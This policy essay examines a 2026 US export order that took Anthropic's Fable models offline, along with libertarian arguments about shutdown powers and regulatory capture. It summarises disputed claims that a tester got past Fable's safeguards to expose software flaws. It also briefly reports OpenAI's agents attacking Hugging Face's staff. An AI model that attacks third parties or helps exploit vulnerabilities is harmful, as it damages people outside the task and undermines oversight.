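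Nationality was a strange dividing line, because if the safeguards had failed badly enough to help criminals, American criminals could have used Fable as easily as foreign ones. The newsletter Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that officials wanted the model offline for everybody and chose export law knowing that Anthropic could comply in no other way. That would explain why the order depended on nationality, though it is an inference about motive. Commerce may not get the same result next time, because Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship, according to HSF Kramer. A company that checks citizenship could obey a similar order without a worldwide shutdown, though its customers would lose some privacy.

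### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Sacks described the result as a working "cyber weapon" and the export control as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

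Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The weakness had exposed a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. The American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a general way through.

Anthropic's fuller account of 30 June added that in one case Fable had also shown how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The first statement had left this out. The omission may not have mattered much, because every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including a small, older one, but it shows why nobody should settle the dispute on the company's word. Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the federal testing office, had called its safeguards extraordinarily strong. That would be a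 striking admission from part of the Commerce Department, but this account also comes from Anthropic.

The government's explanations did not quite match. Sacks implied that a repair would have been enough. An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. No repair by Anthropic could have met that condition. The controls ended within a few weeks and after a repair, so the outcome fits either explanation.

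In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, argues that the company's account and Sacks's cannot both be true and that no public evidence shows which is. He was not neutral, since his engineers had used an earlier Mythos model to fix 271 bugs in the Firefox browser. But more than 80 security leaders also called the shutdown reckless, arguing that similar abilities already existed elsewhere. In a British government test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyber-attack in two of ten attempts, and the earlier Mythos model did so in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, and Mythos 5 was newer than the version tested. Still, the result makes it doubtful that removing one company's models could have kept such abilities from attackers for long.

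### OpenAI asks first

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for this. Chief executive Sam Altman called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, collects these statements and argues that the steps together amounted to licensing, although no single one did.

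OpenAI received no order, so its decision was voluntary in the narrow sense. But de facto licensing can work without an order if a company expects refusal to hurt it more than delay, and two weeks after Anthropic's models were forced offline, OpenAI had good reason to expect that. The progressive centre's view had support on the right. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that usually favours lighter rules for technology, had already described the executive order as an involuntary licensing regime in practice.

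Outsiders cannot easily test the description, because the White House has not published the voluntary framework it finished around the end of July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models. When the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act, the government withheld all 30 records it found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government did so despite an agreement reached with the group in September. Keeping the government's hacking tests secret is easy to defend, since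 a list of them would help people cheat, but hiding the definition of a covered model is harder to justify because companies need it to know whether the framework applies to them.

In October the legal publication Lawfare used the phrase "de facto AI model licensing system" in a headline. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress report, so the two articles do not independently confirm each other. The label seems fair for the summer of 2026, when two leading developers waited for official consent before a full release. Whether it describes a lasting system depends on what happens when a company declines to take part, and on the wording of the seven-page framework, which is not public.

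### Worse than a regulator?

The day after the order, Frazier (2026) argued in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* that it met none of several old legal principles. People should be able to learn what the law is before they act, but the public heard about the order from Anthropic, and hardly anyone had expected it. Officials should do only what the law clearly authorises, and the authority for this order was doubtful. They should also treat like cases alike, yet other companies with comparable models received no letter.

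Other libertarians concluded that informal power was worse than the formal approval agency they had spent the spring opposing. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, argues that even a heavy-handed FDA-style agency must work within a statute, give technical reasons and hear appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, published in Neil Chilson's newsletter Out of Control, predicts that companies will hold back new models if they can't tell what might provoke the next order. R Street worries more about precedent, because any later administration can now use the same tool against any company it finds inconvenient. It also says that foreign governments have learned not to depend on American models.

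The comparison holds for a single decision, since a company would surely prefer a published test and a right of appeal to a letter on a Friday evening. It holds less clearly for the total burden, because a formal agency would examine every covered model from every developer for as long as the law lasted, while the June order stopped one company's two newest models for 18 days. Someone who objects to control mainly because it slows innovation might reasonably prefer an occasional order like June's, though someone who objects mainly to arbitrary power would not. Chilson's prediction could change that assessment if fear of another letter delays many launches, but nobody has measured that effect.

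Safety advocates disliked the order for much the same reasons but drew the opposite lesson. Transformer called it the worst version of a licensing regime but maintained that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would review each frontier model for 30 days before release. For an acute threat, the agency could spend 72 hours checking the claim and then impose a temporary restriction, which would lapse unless it issued a written finding within 30 days. A narrow fault might require only a repair and closer monitoring, so officials would have options short of a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic also wants the government to have statutory power to block unsafe releases.

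The two camps agree on more than their language suggests. Londoño and Chilson also ask Congress for a statute with clear standards, and Rasser's expiry dates would address many of their objections. The camps disagree about whether the law should mainly restrain officials or equip them, and about whether every model should wait for review.

Both camps can overlook that a new shutdown law would not remove the government's export power. An official who found the new procedure too slow could still write another letter. Representative Lieu argues that a statute would replace improvised power with limited power, but that would happen only if Congress also ended or restricted this use of the export power. The Center for American Progress recognizes this problem more clearly than most, and wants disclosure and judicial review to apply to any restriction on a model, whichever law the government invokes.

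### Was it retaliation?

Many critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic because it disliked the company. Some evidence supports them. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. But the complaint came from Amazon, a major Anthropic investor that stood to lose from the company's troubles, and Commerce lifted the controls in less than three weeks. The restraint on GPT-5.6 also counts against the theory, since the administration had no comparable feud with OpenAI. However, it strengthens the charge of de facto licensing, because it suggests that officials were supervising the whole industry.

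With one letter, a cabinet secretary removed a product used by a vast number of people. He gave no public reasons and met no obstacle in court before he chose to relent. Libertarians can fairly say that the danger of officials shutting down a private AI product is no longer hypothetical. The public cannot tell whether he abused the power, because the evidence he acted on remains secret and the known facts are consistent with revenge, honest overreaction or a sensible precaution. A single case is also not enough to judge how often officials would misuse such a power if they held it permanently.

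### In the courts

The first legal challenge to the June order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which has staff in Canada. It sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute gave Commerce the authority to issue the order. Rasser thinks Legion's most important argument is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides something of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had relied on that doctrine in February to strike down Trump's emergency tariffs. But Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and courts usually dismiss challenges to orders that are no longer in force. They make an exception for brief actions that are likely to happen again, and this case would fit that exception well.

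Anthropic negotiated over the export controls instead of suing. HSF Kramer suggests that negotiating may also get other companies faster and better results. This is sensible advice for a company losing customers every day, but if every company follows it, the courts will never decide whether the government has this power.

The Pentagon dispute did reach judgment, and the courts split. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the two designations unlawful. On 25 September a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had enough grounds to treat Claude's continued presence in its systems as a security risk under a 2018 procurement law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The free-market Taxpayers Protection Alliance and the American Civil Liberties Union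 had filed briefs for Anthropic, and Joel Thayer, the conservative critic of libertarian AI policy, had filed one for the government.

Press Rundown reports that the restrictions the court upheld cover the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon work, a much narrower scope than the commercial boycott Hegseth announced. Even so, CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the range of conduct that can make a supplier a "risk" and leaves contractors unsure where they stand. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

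The D.C. Circuit would also hear appeals under the AI Kill Switch Act. In the Pentagon case, the court took five and a half months to rule after agreeing that the matter was urgent, far longer than the 18 days the June shutdown lasted.

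## Is the power to shut down an AI model too much power?

Many libertarians would object to a shutdown power even if officials had so far used it well, for reasons that predate AI. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist whose work most of them draw on, argued that officials should act only under rules that people know in advance, and that no official can gather the information needed to judge what people would lose under a ban. Later writers added that emergency powers outlast emergencies and that stopping a program that produces words is a kind of censorship.

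### Rules and orders

Hayek (1944) argued in *The Road to Serfdom* that a free country differs from an arbitrary one because its government follows rules that it fixed and announced beforehand. People can then predict when officials will use force against them, and plan accordingly. Hayek compared such rules to a highway code, which tells drivers how to behave at a junction but lets them choose where to go. He thought that an official who gives orders to particular people has to decide whose interests matter more, and so can't be impartial.

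Hayek accepted a role for the state and thought "laissez faire" a misleading name for his view. He accepted factory laws and building regulations, even unwise ones, provided that they were meant to last and that officials did not use them to help or harm particular people. But he did not think legality was enough, because if a statute lets a board do whatever it pleases, everything the board does is legal but nobody can foresee what it will do.

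The June order against Anthropic fairly clearly fails this test. Rozenshtein found its legal basis plausible but called the letter "standardless", and Hayek's distinction explains how both can be true. Londoño complained in July that nobody outside the government knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Klaassen and Frazier raise Hayek's question for Congress when they ask who would use a kill switch, on what and when. *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) similarly argues that lawmakers have moved quickly to restrain AI companies while leaving few clear limits on the government's power to punish them.

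The House bill does better because it names the responsible official and lists the incidents that permit an order. But it still relies on the word "proportionate", and Hayek blamed the decline of the rule of law partly on words like "fair" and "reasonable", which leave the real decision to whoever applies them. The bill is harder to reconcile with the stricter reading of Hayek in *Hayek and the Rule of Law*, an article in a New York University law journal, which gives as his first principle that government must never coerce anyone except to enforce a known rule. Under the bill, a company could meet every requirement and still lose its model because the model did something nobody expected.

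That reading would probably also rule out quarantining a traveller who was exposed to Ebola but has broken no rule, a power that health officers have and many libertarians accept. The rule-of-law argument does hold against a loosely written power, but that is a stronger reason to write the power tightly than to have no statute at all, because without one officials resort to what the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* calls "ad hoc legal contortions", as they did in June.

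### What officials cannot know

Hayek's second argument, from *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), is that much of the knowledge an economy runs on cannot be collected in one office. It consists of facts about particular times and places rather than scientific knowledge. A shipper, for example, knows which steamer is about to sail half empty. Such facts change daily and lose their detail when a statistician adds them up.

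Prices let people act on this knowledge without collecting it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin, starting with those who can most easily do without it. Hardly any of them need to know the cause.

A shutdown order operates without prices to show who needs the model most. One customer may be using it to draft birthday messages and another to repair software that a hospital needs that night. Both lose access at the same moment, and the second can't pay more to keep it. The official who signs the order doesn't see either customer's needs. In June, Rozenshtein pointed out that barring Anthropic's foreign employees might exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the fault.

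But Hayek conceded that a well-chosen body of experts may command the best available scientific knowledge, though somebody still has to choose them well. Whether a model's safeguards can be broken is largely a scientific question. Prices also leave out harm to strangers. A customer who pays for a model doesn't pay for the damage when someone else uses it to break into a bank, so prices give no better information about that cost than officials have.

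Nor does an official always need to know the cost precisely. Suppose that there is a 1% chance of a model causing $100 billion of damage over the next ten days, and that a ten-day shutdown would prevent it. The expected benefit is:

1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

If officials guess that the shutdown will cost $100 million, the true cost could be nine times as high and the order would still be right. If the chance of disaster is only 0.01%, the expected benefit falls to $10 million, and the same guess would count heavily against the order. Hayek's argument therefore weakens as the danger becomes larger and better established.

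Officials can misjudge the danger as well as the cost. AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* reports that the weakness prompting the June order also existed in less capable models that had been public since October 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) claim more broadly that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, although they think the United States could regulate it at home without stifling competition.

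Testers could have prevented this mistake by checking the older models in June, but nobody can know the circumstances of millions of customers. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while gathering the information and legal authority they would need to regulate competently later. Libertarians might accept gathering the information, but their next argument warns against giving governments the authority.

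### Powers that outlast the emergency

The economist Robert Higgs made the best-known version of the ratchet argument in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In a war or depression, the public demands action and the government takes new powers, often hiding the cost by commanding people instead of taxing them. Conscription, for example, lets it pay soldiers less than they would accept as volunteers. When the crisis ends, the government gives back some of its powers but not all. Agencies, favoured industries and legal precedents remain, and the public has grown used to them, so the government enters the next crisis with more power than it had before the last one.

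Reason's *In the Name of Emergency* argues that Americans now live under two constitutions, a normal one that protects individual rights and a "Crisis Constitution" that overrides it in emergencies. It warns that in an age of permanent emergency, the second may replace the first.

American law has good examples. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country, relying on the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress had passed in 1917 to fight Germany. The main export control statute lapsed in 1994, and for most of the next 24 years presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year. In 2018 Congress passed a permanent replacement, the law that Commerce used against Anthropic.

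The quantitative evidence is more mixed. Federal spending fell from about 43% of national output in 1944 to about 11% in 1948, close to the 10% of 1940, so the largest emergency expansion in American history was mostly reversed within four years. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the world's largest welfare states, which suggests that governments also grow for reasons other than war. Higgs could answer that spending is a poor measure, because a power can remain in law and cost nothing until a government uses it. This is a fair point, but it makes the thesis hard to refute, since almost any old law could count as a retained power.

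The June episode fits the subtler version. Commerce lifted its order after 18 days, so the restriction did not outlast the emergency. But the precedent remains, because neither Congress nor any court has barred the department from issuing another.

In a passage that the Mises Institute reproduces, Hayek accepts that somebody must receive powers that nobody normally holds when an enemy attacks, lawless violence breaks out or a natural disaster strikes. He also warns that emergencies have always been the pretext for eroding liberty. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he proposed that whoever declares an emergency should not wield the powers that follow, and should keep only the right to revoke them. The House bill gives both roles to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who determines that an incident has occurred and issues the order.

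The political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar puts less weight on formal safeguards. In her account, liberal values still apply in emergencies, and informal norms and ordinary politics continue to restrain officials. The quick end to the June order offers some support for this view, since security experts, customers and the government's own allies all complained. But informal restraints work best for a company with powerful friends and a famous product, and an obscure developer would need written safeguards.

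### Is a shutdown censorship?

American courts almost always reject prior restraints, which are government bans on expression before publication. In a free-speech analysis of a draft federal AI bill, published just after the June order, the Cato Institute argues that AI tools are speech because they express their developers' views and choices and help users express their own. An official who can switch off a model can therefore silence all of this expression at once. In *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, Byrne (2026), a lawyer who campaigns against internet censorship, goes further and argues that a global halt to AI would need control over speech and publication of a kind that no Western society has seen.

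The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department classed encryption as a munition and told him he needed an arms-export licence. Bernstein sued in 1995, and the government later moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit appeals panel ruled for him, two to one. The majority reasoned that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers write it partly to explain ideas to one another. It held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and offered no proper review in court.

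This is not settled law, though libertarians sometimes treat it that way. The Ninth Circuit agreed a few months later to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the opinion. Commerce then relaxed its rules, and the case ended in 2003 without a final appeals ruling. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were valid. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* overstates the opposite case by claiming that the encryption fight settled the government's power to control intangible code. Officials kept the power in their regulations, but the courts never finally decided how far the Constitution lets them use it.

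*Bernstein* fits a hosted model badly in any case. Bernstein wanted to show his code to people who would read it, while a customer of Fable 5 never sees the model's code. Developers who publish their weights have a better claim to the precedent, though weights are billions of numbers that no human reads for ideas. For a hosted service, the better argument is that users read the model's answers, and the Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information as well as to send it. But judges have not agreed that a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's output was speech.

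Even if a model's output qualifies as protected speech, whether the government may shut the model down depends largely on its reason for acting. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that had closed a newspaper for printing scandalous attacks on officials. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), it let New York close a bookshop because customers were using the premises for prostitution. The bookshop sold protected books, but the state had not acted because of them. An order against a model that is breaking into other companies' computers resembles the bookshop case. Courts would very probably block an order against a model for giving unwelcome political answers, since that resembles the newspaper case.

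The June order falls between the two. Officials feared that Fable would tell users how to find and exploit software flaws, which is information that works almost like a tool. The Supreme Court has recently allowed the government some latitude in such cases. In January 2025 it unanimously upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that free speech was at stake but accepted the government's concern about data collection.

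Companies may do better with narrower arguments. The export regulations exempt software that is already widely available, and federal sanctions law bars the president from blocking "informational materials". Harvard Law Review interprets both as written protections for free access to information, and notes that Legion LegalTech used the sanctions exception in its lawsuit against the June order. That exception is not in the export statute, so it might not help against another letter from the Commerce Department.

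Punishing a company for its opinions is a separate wrong. Noble and McSherry (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the civil-liberties group that backed Bernstein, argue in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* that the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic violated the First Amendment. A retaliation claim can rest on what the company's executives said, so it does not require anyone to decide whether a model's output is speech. The Fordham law professor Thomas Lee, however, opposes constitutional rights for frontier AI companies in government contracts, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Lee on Constitutional Rights for Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Whether or not he is right, his argument concerns what the government buys, while a shutdown also stops sales to everyone else.

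If courts did treat shutdown orders as restraints on speech, the House bill's procedure would be hard to defend. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court said that a censor must go to court promptly, must prove the case there, and may hold up the film only briefly before the court rules. Under the bill, the company has to go to court, and the order has no expiry date.

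### Powers that officials and companies already hold

Supporters of a shutdown power can point out that officials already stop the sale or use of dangerous things without much public alarm. But existing American law is more careful about such powers than the House bill in several ways.

| Power | What officials must find | Who reviews the decision | What customers can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration food recall | A reasonable probability that food is contaminated, or hides an allergen, and will cause serious illness or death | The agency itself, at a hearing within two days | Other brands stay on the shelf |
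| Emergency suspension of a pilot's or airline's certificate | An emergency affecting air safety | A separate board, within five days of a petition | Other airlines keep flying |
| Closure of a failing bank | A ground listed in the statute, such as insolvency | A federal court, if the bank sues within 30 days | Insured deposits, usually within a working day or two |
| House AI bill | One of four kinds of incident | The same official within five days, then a court with no deadline | A notice |

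The aviation timetable is almost the same as the bill's. A pilot has 48 hours to ask for a review of whether an emergency exists, and the answer must come within five days. But the pilot asks the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration and can suspend that agency's order, whereas an AI company would ask the same official who had shut it down.

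These comparisons don't show that AI officials would act as competently as existing regulators. Food inspectors can test for salmonella, and bank supervisors can examine a balance sheet. There is no comparable measure of when a model has become too dangerous, so an AI official would have to rely more on judgment. A recall also usually affects one product or batch, while a shutdown could remove a service that thousands of other businesses use in their own products. Some libertarians would also abolish several of the existing powers.

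Private companies hold similar power. A developer can withdraw a model, block a customer or change what the model will discuss, without giving its customers a hearing. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance, one company was setting limits on the military of a democratic country. Many people approved of those limits, but they might not approve of limits set by another company.

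Libertarians usually answer that customers can leave a company, but citizens can't opt out of government. That difference is real, and it is largest when several developers offer similar models. It shrinks when only two or three firms can build the best ones. Being able to leave also doesn't protect people who were never customers, such as the staff of Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents attacked their company in July. Hayek recognized that private control could be concentrated too. In the 1945 essay, he called monopoly a halfway house between central planning and competition, and said that few people like it when they see it.

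### Nozick on risk

Those bystanders matter a great deal in libertarian theory. The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick wrote the theory's most influential academic defence, *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick describes rights as a boundary around each person that others may not cross without consent, and asks why people should not be free to cross it whenever they pay full compensation afterwards. One of his answers is that this would cause fear. If anyone could break your arm and pay for it, you would worry even if nobody ever did, and the many people who worried but were never attacked would receive no compensation.

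Risk makes the problem harder, because a risky act may cross nobody's boundary. Every car journey carries some small chance of killing a stranger. Forbidding all such risks would make ordinary life impossible, while permitting them all would leave rights with little force. Nozick admits that the natural-rights tradition offers no clear figure at which a risk becomes a violation, and he sets out three policies:

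1. Forbid the risky act and punish anyone who does it, even if no harm results.
2. Permit it, provided that the person who acts compensates anyone who is actually harmed.
3. Permit it, provided that the person who acts compensates everyone exposed to the risk.

The second resembles ordinary liability law, which most libertarians prefer, but it works only if whoever causes the harm can pay for it. If an AI company worth $500 billion caused $2 trillion of damage, three-quarters of the loss would go unpaid even if the court took everything the company owned, and anyone killed would receive nothing. Nozick's framework thus allows a libertarian to support forbidding some risks in advance, and catastrophic risks from AI look like strong candidates.

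He attaches a condition, which he calls the principle of compensation. His example is a person with epilepsy who might have a seizure at the wheel. Others may forbid that person to drive, but they must compensate the person for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. They owe this because driving is a normal and important part of life and the driver may never have hurt anyone. They would owe nothing to someone they forbade to play Russian roulette on strangers. The compensation need only cover the person's disadvantage compared with other people, not everything the person loses.

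It isn't obvious which example a frontier developer resembles. The company's claim is weaker because hardly anyone trains frontier models, so a ban takes away no ordinary part of life. Its customers have a stronger claim, since a small clinic that loses its records software over a danger it did not create is in much the same position as the driver with epilepsy.

Nozick also thought that a person facing punishment was entitled to information showing that the procedure for judging guilt was reliable and fair. A shutdown is not a punishment, but if the same principle applied, a verbal account of the evidence, which is all Anthropic received in June, would probably not have satisfied it.

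Other libertarians rejected this approach. Murray Rothbard, an economist who wanted no state, argued that once people may use force against merely risky conduct, there is no limit to what they can forbid. He would have required a direct and obvious threat. To answer him, Nozick would have had to say how much risk justifies force, and he never did. He also left open whether people may violate rights to prevent what he called "catastrophic moral horror". So a libertarian who follows Nozick has good reason to oppose every shutdown power if they think the danger from AI is speculative, but no firm reason to if they think AI might kill millions.

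### What would make the power less arbitrary

The trigger matters most, because it determines how much discretion the official has. A workable trigger would name specific dangers, such as a model spreading to computers that its developer doesn't control, and require a serious risk to life or essential services. It would also put the order closer to the bookshop than to the newspaper. A trigger as vague as "a model that worries the Secretary" would fail Hayek's test even if Congress enacted it.

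Krikorian, who has supported other attempts at reviewable AI oversight, asks who would decide to shut down a model and on what evidence. Rozenshtein recounts that days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that officials should rely on outside assessment before blocking a model. Officials may have good reasons to keep an attack technique from the public, but a judge can read secret evidence, and the developer has to see enough of it to fix the problem. Published results also help people outside the company. In the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026), Londoño asks whether a company that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage if the government had approved the model, which nobody can determine from an unpublished testing framework.

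Expiry dates are the natural answer to Higgs, but they work imperfectly. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades, mostly without debate. A second renewal could therefore require a vote. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but would also let Congress override the decision.

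An appeal does little good if the official who gave the order decides it, or if the decision comes after the customers have left. Aviation appeals go to a separate body with a five-day deadline, which shows that an appeal can be both fast and independent. Customers who depend on an AI model should probably be able to appeal too, since they know the local facts that Hayek thought no central office could collect.

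Congress has discussed compensation less than any other safeguard. American courts seldom require it when the government destroys property to prevent harm. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down healthy-looking cedar trees that carried a disease fatal to apple orchards, without paying the owners for the trees' value. Paying an AI company for every shutdown would reward it for building something dangerous, and might make officials too timid in a real emergency. The government could avoid most of these problems by paying only when an independent review finds that the danger did not exist. A company that takes in $20 million a day from a model would lose $360 million in revenue during an 18-day shutdown. The Treasury could easily afford to pay that, but a cabinet secretary would be embarrassed to explain it.

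## Do regulators come to serve the firms they regulate?

Judges and expiry dates can restrain an official who is hostile to a company, but they do much less to restrain one who is too friendly. Libertarians often think the friendly official is the likelier problem, because a company has strong reason to court its regulator and most of the public has little reason to watch. Economists have explained in some detail how this kind of capture could happen, but they have had more trouble showing how often it does.

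### What an industry wants from the state

The Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that an industry usually acquires the regulation that governs it, and that officials run that regulation mainly for the industry's benefit. He treated burdensome rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, as exceptions.

In Stigler's account, an industry can ask the state for money or for barriers to new competitors. It can seek limits on substitutes for its product, as butter makers did with margarine, or support for goods and services used with it, as airlines did with airport subsidies. It can also ask the state to fix prices, which companies find hard to do alone because each is tempted to undercut the rest.

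A cash subsidy is less useful to an industry than it sounds, because it attracts new companies that want a share. Stigler's example was the quota on imported oil, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Refiners would have valued $2.5 billion in cash just as highly if they could have kept newcomers from sharing it. Stigler therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry.

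The proposals for AI differ considerably in how they would affect new firms. Pre-market approval is a form of entry control. The House kill-switch bill would mainly burden established firms, because its revenue threshold would exempt most newcomers.

### Why a few companies can outbid millions of customers

Take an invented example. A licensing rule protects five companies from new competitors, prices rise, and each of 100 million households pays $3 a year more:

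100 million × $3 = $300 million

The companies gain $40 million each, or $200 million together, and the other $100 million is wasted on paperwork and inefficiency. The country would be better off without the rule. But each company could sensibly spend millions of dollars a year defending it, while a household that spent an evening reading about it would lose more than $3 worth of time.

If each household paid 20 cents, together they could spend $20 million on lobbyists. But a household that kept its 20 cents would gain just as much if the lobbying succeeded, so few would pay. The companies are also tempted to let others pay, but there are only five of them, and each would gain enough to justify lobbying alone. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago centre named after Stigler, traces this part of the argument to Mancur Olson, an economist who studied why small groups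 organise more easily than large ones.

Elections don't solve the problem, because people vote for representatives and rarely on individual rules. Stigler pointed out that a representative who turned down requests from ten industries would face ten well-funded opponents. Hardly any voter would notice the small saving from each refusal.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from the railways. Trucks competed best over short distances, so railways with short hauls had the most to lose. As the theory predicted, states with longer average rail hauls allowed heavier trucks, as did states whose farmers owned more trucks. Together with road quality, these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The theory did worse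 on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and dentists, where Stigler admitted that the results were "not robust" and more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant.

Capture can benefit small firms most, though critics of AI rules usually assume that it benefits the largest. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms had votes and sympathy in Congress out of proportion to their output. Rules that impose fixed costs benefit large firms instead. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) cites the economist Sam Peltzman's example of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, whose costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman's version of the theory is less absolute than Stigler's, since he accepts that a rule can reduce competition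 and still do more good than harm.

### Respectable allies

Companies seldom ask openly for protection from competition. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how they can get it anyway, using the example of laws that close liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers support the laws because they can sell illegal liquor while the legal shops are shut. Baptists support them on moral grounds, which gives politicians a reason they can repeat in public.

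Yandle came to this view while reviewing proposed federal rules in the 1970s. He had expected to teach the regulators economics, but many of them already knew plenty, and some companies were afraid he would get rid of costly rules. He also noticed that regulators have their own reasons to prefer a uniform rule. It is easier to enforce and leaves less room for blame, even if a flexible rule would cut the same amount of pollution for less money.

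The theory is easy to misuse, because almost any good rule will benefit some company. A bootlegger's support for Sunday closing laws doesn't show that Sunday drinking is harmless. Self-interested companies also don't always want more regulation. Susan Dudley, who worked in government under several administrations, extends the theory to a period of deregulation in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) and finds that the moral arguments that succeed vary greatly from one administration to another.

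### Jobs and information

An official may go easy on a company that might offer a job later. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) maps moves from government to companies widely, but a move alone doesn't show that the official did the new employer a favour. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) offer stronger evidence in *Revolving Doors and Regulatory Capture*, which found that American patent examiners granted considerably more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other likely employers, and it led to lower-quality patents, judged by how often later patents cited them. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they say that to their knowledge nobody had previously linked regulators' individual decisions to the firms that hired them. The result may not carry over fully to AI, since the approval of a frontier model would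 draw far more scrutiny than a single patent.

Banning officials from later taking industry jobs would make it harder for an AI agency to recruit. The agency would have to hire from the small group of people whom the developers also want, and some would refuse a post that closed off their next one. The hope of a private career also gives officials a reason to show competence. In a theoretical model by the economists De Chiara and Schwarz, letting officials take industry jobs only on conditions tied to what they reported as regulators usually works better than a blanket ban.

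Regulators also depend on companies for facts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, let Boeing employees do part of the certification of Boeing's aircraft. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the research, describes a standard three-party model of this problem. A legislature asks a regulator to find out something that a company knows, such as its true costs. If the company profits from the legislature's ignorance, it will bribe the regulator to keep quiet, perhaps with the promise of a job. The legislature can respond by rewarding the regulator for disclosure, or by reducing what the company gains from secrecy.

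Dependence on companies can also bias regulators who are not corrupt. In Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a collection of studies, the political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that an honest regulator of a complicated industry may have to rely on the companies and so write rules that favour them. The result may still be better than banning the activity or leaving it alone. AI regulators are obvious candidates for this kind of dependence. In June, Anthropic promised to provide the government with staff and computing power for joint research, which would help officials understand its models but also give them a reason to rely on the company.

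### The airlines

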